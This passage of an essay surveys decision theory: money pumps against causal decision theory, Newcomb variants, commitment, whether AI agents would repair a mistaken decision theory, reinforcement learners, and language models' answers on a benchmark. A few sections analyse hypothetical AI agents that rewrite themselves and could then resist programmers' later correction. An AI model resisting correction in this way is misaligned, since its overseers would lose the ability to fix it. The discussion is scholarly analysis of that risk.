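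He compares this to a similar defense of CDT in Death in Damascus. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving, and CDT's advice would no longer change as he decided. But the man in the original story has no such coin. Meacham also considers a version by Reed Richter in which the man starts halfway between the two cities and decides step by step which way to walk. Either city is an hour away. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. Each step toward a city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so CDT recommends turning back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, although he knew at the start that this would happen and would have committed himself then to walking straight to one of the cities if he could.

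A weaker principle seems right to Meacham: we should not blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid unless the agent binds herself. But this doesn't help CDT or EDT, because cohesive decision theory, which prescribes whatever the agent would have bound herself to do, permits Eve to stop in time without binding herself. Meacham counts such cases as marks against the standard theories, to be weighed with everything else, not as refutations.

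### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

Eve's problem requires an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, but Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer show in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) that a CDT agent can also lose money in an ordinary sale. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent can buy at most one. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

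The seller leaves at most one box empty, so the agent's probabilities that the first box is full and that the second is full add up to at least 1. The agent must therefore give at least one box a probability of one half or more of being full. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more, which is at least $0.50 above the price, and buys it. But whichever box the agent buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left it empty. On average, the agent receives 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, for its dollar and so loses $0.25. An EDT agent treats buying a box as evidence that the box is empty, so it buys nothing.

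Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step. The seller has made her prediction and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent knows that if the sale goes ahead, it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So it pays the $0.20, and is certain to be worse off than if it had kept its money on both days.

These figures leave little margin for error in the seller's predictions. She profits on the boxes only if she is right more than two thirds of the time, and the agent pays the opt-out fee only if she is right more than about 73% of the time. If the agent could choose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome she cannot predict, it would gain $0.50 on average. Pettigrew's point about tools also applies, since doing badly in one sale doesn't show that CDT does badly overall. But on Monday the CDT agent itself regards Tuesday's purchase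 as a loss and pays to prevent it.

The Binding Principle excuses the agent only if it could have bound itself before the seller made her prediction. Suppose instead that it could bind itself on Monday, after the seller had already predicted, with the same accuracy, which choice it would bind itself to. Using CDT, the agent would still put the chance that one of the boxes is full at one half or more. It would bind itself to buy that box, expecting to gain at least $0.50, and would lose $0.25 on average. Son-of-CDT fails to account for earlier predictions in the same way.

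### Newcomb Insurance

In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed used a similar problem, which he calls Newcomb Insurance, to attack the main argument for taking both boxes. That argument appeals to the principle that people should not choose an act if they know that a particular alternative would leave them better off. Schwarz sets out the problem in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

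The clear box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right. These are its total winnings in dollars:

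| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet on wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on accurate | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on wrong | 175 | −25 |

A CDT agent will bet that the prediction was accurate, and it can foresee this when it chooses its boxes. If it expects that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, it does better by taking one box, and if it expects the opposite, by taking both. So it ends up in the first row or the third. But the fourth row is $50 better than the first in both columns, and the second is likewise $50 better than the third, so the agent knows beforehand that another pair of choices would leave it $50 better off. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists cannot appeal to the principle for single acts when their own theory violates it for sequences of acts.

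Schwarz replies that the principle concerns what the agent can control. The agent chooses boxes first and bets later, and at neither time can it make both choices. Its later acts are like those of another person. If two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, each might have done better under some other combination of choices, but neither could have brought it about alone. The principle requires an agent to make the most of its present situation, so it need not hold for sequences of choices.

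The reply is consistent, but it means that the agent's plans and choices can disagree even though its desires are the same at both stages and it learns nothing surprising between them. Schwarz grants that one might have expected plans and choices to agree under these conditions. He also finds it strange that the advice depends on whether we count the two choices as one decision or two, and he explains this by the different control the agent has in each case.

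### Which kinds of consistency survive?

The details depend on how CDT treats cases in which deciding on an act changes how good it looks. Permissive CDT lets an agent choose any option that looks best when she supposes she will choose it. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz favors, allows only the best of these options. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz tests both versions against four principles that connect plans with acts. He considers finite sequences of choices in which the agent's basic desires stay the same and no relevant news arrives.

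| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If an agent may choose a plan, she may choose each of its acts in turn | Holds, apart from some peculiar cases | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts after the earlier ones | Fails | Fails |
| If she may choose a plan at the start, she may choose the rest of it after carrying out the first part | Holds | Fails |
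| If a plan is best supposing she will follow it, each of its acts is best on the same supposition after the earlier ones | Holds under two further assumptions | Holds under the same assumptions |

The first assumption is that the agent is always certain what she would do later after each choice she could make now. The second is that if she is certain that she will do A now and B later, she is also certain that she would do B later if she did A now.

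The second principle fails because CDT sometimes ranks a plan highest only while the agent expects not to follow it. In Newcomb Insurance, taking both boxes and betting on a wrong prediction looks best to an agent who expects to take one box. Once she has taken both, she no longer has reason to think the predictor predicted she would take one box, so the bet no longer looks good.

The counterexample to the first principle adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance. The agent can toss it to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the decision to toss but not the result. If the agent could bind itself to a complete plan, the only plan it could stably choose would be to toss the coin and bet on a wrong prediction, which is worth $75 on average. If it makes the two choices separately, under best-equilibrium CDT it should take one box and bet on an accurate prediction, which yields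 $125. Schwarz points out that the agent should therefore decline the power to bind itself. Having that power would be bad news about what the predictor had put in the box.

So an agent does not always lose money when its acts differ from its plans. In a comment on the post, however, Gallow described a case where it does. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the cycle. The box that a reliable predictor expected the agent to end up with is empty. The next box in the cycle holds $100, and the one after that costs the agent $100.

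Suppose the agent has picked A, and let x be its probability that it will keep A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If she expected it to switch, A holds the bill for $100 and B is empty. Keeping A is therefore worth $100x − $100, and switching is worth $100x − $60. Switching is better by $40 for every x, so a CDT agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box, which it could have picked for free at the start.

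Schwarz answers that an agent with no stable choice among the boxes should remain undecided. He thinks the agent should keep its box if the predictor can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end, but he agrees that it has to switch if she can. He suspects that learning the outcome of one's own indecision counts as new information, which would put the case outside the scope of his principles, but he still finds the case worrying.

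### Deciding before the boxes arrive

Wolfgang Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) he argues that a causal theorist should take one box even without self-modification or a contract. CDT usually treats a choice as a single event, but Spohn separates the decision (the beliefs and desires that end in an intention) from the act it causes. A decision made early enough can have effects besides the act.

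His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and because she knows this, it seems she can't form the intention.

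Spohn replies that if she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking. By ordinary causal reasoning, she should then decide to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Having decided includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon. He thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision influences both the prediction and the act, and that the agent should then decide to take only one box because of what that decision causes.

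This differs from following correlations in general. If a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, Spohn says that people who have the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn disagrees with Eells, who devised the tickle defense, about what caused the prediction. Eells traced it to some unknown factor that also influences the agent's decision.

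One objection is that an agent may first hear about the boxes when it is already standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that such an agent may discover, by deliberating, that being rational had committed it to one box all along. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be like this too. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem. If he is right, only an agent that will reopen the question on Friday needs the causal theorist's Monday edit.

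Schmied (2026) proposes to end the dispute by dividing the subject in two. Decision theory would still be about which choices are rational. A separate "commitment theory" would be about a single, very general resolution, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. A causal theorist could make this commitment and leave the $1,000 on the table while still calling that choice irrational. According to Schmied, the commitment leads to the same choices as FDT if one adds a correct account of counterfactuals. The timing of the commitment hardly matters for humans, because their earlier selves have not been predicted precisely enough.

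Schmied doesn't prefer this framing and thinks FDT's supporters are closer to the truth. Wei Dai objected in a comment that the framing gives up too much. He would want to rule out a more elegant account of rationality, on which one should always do what is rational, before conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that one could instead say rationality has two facets. Another commenter wondered whether he had just committed himself to always saying $9 in a bargaining game over $10, which shows that the resolution settles little until someone works out what it covers.

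The proposal also leaves one disagreement unresolved. Suppose someone who has never made such a commitment faces Omega's bomb. A causal theorist can tell her to take the glitter, and commitment theory gives her no reason to do otherwise. Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb, whether or not she ever resolved to follow FDT.

### Stable and foolish

Even if instability is a fault, stability does little to recommend a theory. Pettigrew observes that a theory that permits every option also permits using itself, so it passes his test while giving no guidance. He also shows that the test is passed by Maximin, a stricter rule that ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. If an agent might face a problem in which every option could turn out as badly as possible, its worst case is the same under any theory, so Maximin ranks no theory above itself.

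A theory that recommends itself can still give bad advice. Maximin recommends itself, but Pettigrew describes two choices in which it serves an agent badly. In the first, the agent can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or a gamble that yields 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. In the second, it can have 1 unit for certain, or a gamble that yields 3 units if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. A Maximin agent takes the certain unit both times and ends up with 2, although gambling both times would have given it 3 whatever the weather. Like the CDT agent that paid $0.20 to avoid the sale, it is certain to end up worse off than it could have been.

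An agent can also be stable because of what it values, like Yudkowsky's CDT agent that would not give up causal reasoning for any amount of money. Its stability reflects how much it values its algorithm and is not evidence about whether the algorithm is good.

One could exclude such agents by requiring that an agent care only about outcomes and not about how it reaches them, but this requirement would not exclude the updateless CDT agent that keeps paying the retro blackmailer.

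## Why would greater intelligence not repair a mistaken decision theory?

An AI system with a bad decision theory might use that theory to conclude, wrongly, that it is the best one available. A commenter made this point in response to *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, an essay on AI design. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* states the expectation that such a system would immediately replace its theory with a better one. This expectation is natural, because choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, and intelligent agents are supposed to be good at decisions. If a CDT agent keeps losing money to blackmailers, for example, it seems that a more capable agent would notice the losses and fix their cause. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents will typically fail in roughly the way the commenter described.

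### Why better forecasts are not enough

Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence improves an agent's forecasts. A more intelligent agent knows more about what is in the boxes, what the predictor will do, and how any successor it builds will behave.
2. Forecasts don't settle what to do. The agent also has to suppose that it takes each of its options, including the ones it will never take, and work out what would follow. Its decision theory tells it how to do the supposing.
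3. A change to the decision theory is one more option. The agent therefore compares making the change with not making it, and it does the supposing in its usual way.
4. So the agent corrects any fault that costs it utility by its own way of supposing. If the fault is in the way of supposing, the agent keeps it unless removing it happens to look profitable by that same standard.

*Why Reflective Stability is Important* has an example of a fault that an agent would correct. A system contains a search routine that always runs 100 times, and more runs would give better results. CDT, EDT and UDT would all approve an edit that raised the number, as long as the extra computing was cheap. (The essay's worry is that the designers proved the system safe on the assumption that the number was exactly 100.)

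A CDT agent refuses the patch that would protect it against retro blackmail, even though it has no false beliefs about its situation and can foresee its loss. It refuses only because it holds fixed what the other instance of its code does.

More evidence wouldn't change the agent's mind, because an agent never observes what would have followed an act it didn't perform. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could therefore agree on every fact about the blackmailer, including how often he targets agents with the patch, and still disagree about whether to install it.

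Better forecasts can even make an agent worse off. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Vladimir Slepnev's in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The program uses proof-based UDT and can simulate the human completely. She can't simulate the program, but she knows it will predict her, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because it would get nothing if it wrote a higher number. She could not have exploited it this way if it had been unable to predict her.

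### Optimization targets

Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. Two agents that value money equally have different targets if one follows CDT and the other EDT.

A single CDT agent also has different targets at different times. If it would accept a rewrite before someone copies it but decline the same rewrite afterward, its target has changed even though its preferences have not. A CDT agent turns itself into Son-of-CDT to prevent further changes, and so keeps the target it had at that moment. An agent can therefore be eager to replace its decision theory without being able to correct what was wrong with it.

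An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to start wanting staples, and greater intelligence would only let it predict more accurately how many paperclips it would lose by changing its goal. Soares and Fallenstein think that an agent likewise has no reason to change how it constructs counterfactuals, even if it becomes more intelligent. Programmers who have given a system the right preferences must therefore also give it a satisfactory optimization target, because by default the system will keep the one it has.

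The parallel with wanting paperclips is imperfect. Wanting paperclips is not a belief, so nothing the agent learns can show that it is false. Many philosophers think there is a correct way to choose, and an agent that cared about finding it could revise its decision theory as it would revise a belief about physics. But the CDT agent in the argument wants only money, so it would care about a proof that CDT is false only if acting on the proof would cause it to have more money.

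As a way around the problem, Soares and Fallenstein consider having programmers instruct the system to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted with more time to think, and to adopt that theory instead of using its own to choose. But the programmers would have to trust the system's decisions while it was finding out, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that anyone understands decision theory well enough even for this.

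### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that this is a reason to avoid building an agent with an imperfect theory X. He argues that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to become Son-of-X, and that if we don't, we are in trouble anyway.

Self-modification doesn't create the original fault, since a CDT agent with no access to its own code would also pay the retro blackmailer. But someone might trust a CDT agent only for some tasks, such as trading shares, while doubting how it handles predictions based on its old code. The agent's choice of successor depends on both abilities.

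Self-modification can also make the fault harder for anyone else to correct. Suppose programmers later discovered a better theory that differed from Son-of-CDT only in how it responded to old predictions. An agent running Son-of-CDT would count switching to the new theory as a loss, so it could resist the change. An agent that had locked in an arbitrary early commitment could resist correction for the same reason.

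Christiano also accepts that a suboptimal decision theory would do some harm, but he thinks other problems are far more likely to lead to disaster by default. One is how to make a powerful search process pursue what its designers intended. He expects progress in decision theory to do little to solve these problems.

How much the agent loses depends on how often others act on information from before the rewrite. An AI system's programmers are the people most likely to have such information. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers do whatever they predict the system will do, and the payoffs are the same as in the copy dilemma. An EDT agent values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. A CDT agent defects, and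 so does Son-of-CDT if the programmers base their prediction on the code they originally wrote.

Christiano thinks there is a reasonably good chance that research on "act-based" systems, which roughly do what an overseer would approve of, one act at a time, will make such problems obsolete. *Approval-directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies such an agent, whose overseer scores each act by its expected utility. The agent uses its own decision theory to get a high score, but the overseer's decision theory determines the score. Which of the two theories describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation. The overseer therefore has some power to correct an agent's mistaken theory, but the overseer's own mistakes can also influence what the agent does.

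### Mistaken by whose standard?

A causal theorist can reply that the CDT agent has nothing to repair. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, Soares concedes the word "reasonable" to causal theorists if they insist that it applies only to two-boxing, and asks how someone who simply wants to succeed should choose. A causal theorist will answer that she wants to succeed too, and that two boxes contain more money than one.

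Formal models can't settle which decision theory is mistaken, because each model assumes a standard of success. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that formalizing Newcomb's problem makes it clear that the optimal strategy is to take one box. A model will give this result if it scores a whole policy by the reward it brings. Sjölander similarly compares theories by what happens when a whole population follows them. A causal decision theorist could use either method to decide what to install on Monday and still think that the rational act on Friday is to take both boxes.

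The argument about intelligence applies whether CDT or FDT is the mistaken theory. Suppose that CDT is correct, and that on Thursday, after the prediction, an FDT agent gets the chance to edit itself to take both boxes. By the causal theorist's standard, the edit gains $1,000. But the FDT agent reasons that if its algorithm accepted such edits, a predictor who is right 99% of the time would almost certainly have foreseen the edit. It expects $990,000 without the edit and $11,000 with it, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid the edit. More intelligence would make it more confident in these figures. Causal theorists who build agents therefore have as much reason as Soares and Fallenstein to choose the right theory at the start.

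### Learning from rewards

Many AI systems learn by trial and error rather than by working out what would follow from each act. Such a system might discover that one-boxing brings higher rewards, without any decision theory to overcome. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues examined whether it would in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021).

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" studies learners that estimate how much reward each act brings in each situation, and that increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In ordinary environments, these learners can find the best policy. In a Newcomblike environment, the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as on its act. For example, human drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know that cars of its type always drive carefully. Careful driving then works less well than it did in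 trials where the other drivers didn't know what to expect.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the learner will take one box, and she fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box is worth 10 and the clear box is worth 5. The average rewards are:

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Taking one box | 10q |
| Taking both boxes | 10q + 5 |
| The whole policy | q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q |

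The best policy is to take one box every time, which brings 10. Suppose the learner starts close to this policy but occasionally tries taking both boxes. The predictor responds to the learner's probabilities, not its choice on a particular trial, so the opaque box is almost always full and taking both boxes usually brings 15. The learner raises its estimate of the reward for two-boxing and does it more often. As it one-boxes less, the opaque box is empty more often and both acts bring less, but two-boxing still brings 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner settles on any policy, it will take both boxes every time and receive 5.

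Bell and colleagues prove this for a wide class of learners. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and it comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates. Then every act that policy chooses must be best for an agent that follows it. Philosophers call such policies ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. The learner's final estimates are 5 for taking two boxes and 0 for taking one, and both are correct for an agent that always takes two.

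A learner that stops exploring early can settle on one box, because it may never find out that taking both would bring 15. In this case, gathering more evidence leads to a lower reward.

The learner does better if the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't surprise her by randomizing. Each act's average reward then doesn't depend on the policy. If the predictor is accurate enough, one-boxing has the higher average reward, and the learner will discover this. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier studies of learners that assign values to whole policies rather than single acts. Those learners usually converge on the policy with the highest expected reward. So experience can correct a learner's estimates, but the learner's designers decide whether it estimates the value of acts or of policies.

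None of these learners could change the way it learned. But suppose the designers added a step before the prediction at which the learner could bind itself to taking one box. Binding itself would bring 10 and staying free would bring 5, so a learner with accurate estimates would come to bind itself. It would do so for the same reason as the CDT agent on Monday, and it would still value acts one at a time.

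### Reasoners who can change their minds

The four-step argument also assumes that the agent applies one theory to everything, including criticism of that theory. People don't do this. Spohn was a two-boxer for decades before he worked out an argument for taking one box. He changed his mind by trying to find out what rational choice is, not by calculating what becoming a one-boxer would cause. Soares and Fallenstein's argument doesn't show that a reasoner like him would keep a mistaken theory, and they acknowledge that a pure CDT agent is an impractical idealization.

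A reasoner that can change its mind might still change it for the worse, or never reach a stable view. Philosophers' opinions give little reason to expect convergence. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal essay from early 2026, reports that about 39% of the professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the most popular answer. In another PhilPapers survey, about 31% favored two boxes, 21% favored one, and 47% gave some other answer. When Nozick put the problem to friends and students, almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they divided almost evenly over what it was.

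These surveys show that able people have argued for half a century without reaching agreement. They are weaker evidence about self-modification, because respondents judged what to do when already facing the boxes, after the prediction. Before the prediction, a causal theorist would commit herself to taking one box, and so would an evidential theorist if she needed to. To find out what successors people would choose, researchers would have to ask them how a successor should respond to a prediction made before the rewrite.

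AI systems may also abandon principles when they reflect on them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen to a system's goals. It treats a plan as a stack of aims, with the most general at the top and the most immediate at the bottom. A good planner reconsiders an aim whenever doing so in light of what it now knows would change its next action. This habit could extend to the top of the stack. If a system would reject one of its most general aims on examination, becoming a better planner could lead it to examine and reject that aim.

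Researchers tested whether models reconsider their approach by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, although only the quadratic formula would work, and recording when the models switched. In a separate experiment, they looked for preferences that the models would want to change. They report that more capable models reconsidered their approach more and had less stable preferences. But both experiments compared only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. If decision theories resemble goals in this respect, a capable system might abandon its original theory but not necessarily adopt a better one.

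### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models can explain and apply all the main decision theories, and their stated opinions have been changing. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a study of how language models answer questions about Newcomblike problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarizes the study as finding that models were more likely to take one box if they reasoned better about decision theory or scored higher on general tests of ability.

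One possible explanation is that all models lean toward EDT and the more capable ones are just better at acting on that tendency. To test this, the researchers asked models both what each theory recommends in a scenario and what they would do in it. A model's general ability still predicted its opinion after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the scenario.

A benchmark called DTBench now covers the same topic. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of the 537, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about the model's attitude. The trend has continued in newer models. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favorable to EDT. Across all the models in the DTBench comparison, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers is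 about 0.8. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

The cause of this correlation is unclear, though it looks like the convergence that the optimist hopes for. More capable models are usually also newer, so the correlation may reflect changes in how companies train them. Newer models may have read more text by people who favor one-boxing, or had more training in games with other agents. If so, developers changed the models' attitudes from outside, perhaps without meaning to, and no system used its own theory to find a better one.

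The answers don't always follow from a single theory either. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven leading models on Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. When the million dollars was replaced with $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010, so EDT and UDT, like CDT, recommend taking both. Grok made this calculation and still took one. These results come from only a few trials, and the author's account settings might have influenced two of the models. In another informal test, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes when asked the ordinary question, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

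Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examined what models do in a game instead of asking for their opinions. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model made ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

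The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent that it couldn't influence, as CDT does. Other models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they still had to assume what it would do otherwise. Most often they assumed it would defect, and in a few cases that it would do the opposite of what they did.

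With the payoffs of the copy dilemma and a similarity score of 60%, cooperating is worth 1.2 under either assumption. Defecting is worth 1 if the other player defects in the remaining 40% of cases, but 1.8 if it does the opposite of the first player in those cases. Two models with the same information and preferences would therefore choose differently if they used different assumptions. They could not determine which assumption to use from a more precise similarity score.

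None of these experiments let a model choose its own successor, and its answers to ordinary Newcomblike problems are a poor guide to what it would choose. An EDT agent and Son-of-CDT can give the same answers to those problems and still disagree when the prediction is based on an older scan. DTBench also does little to distinguish EDT from FDT. Emery Cooper analyzed the benchmark's results and found 17 ordinary attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. In Cooper's judgment, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them.

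One DTBench question, described in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, comes closer to the choice of a successor. Alice is programming an AI agent, and her AI assistant notices that the training will make the agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which the benchmark records as the CDT answer. The comment calls such questions "confounded" because someone can give the CDT answer without agreeing with CDT. The question also concerns what an assistant owes Alice rather than which rule the assistant would write for itself.
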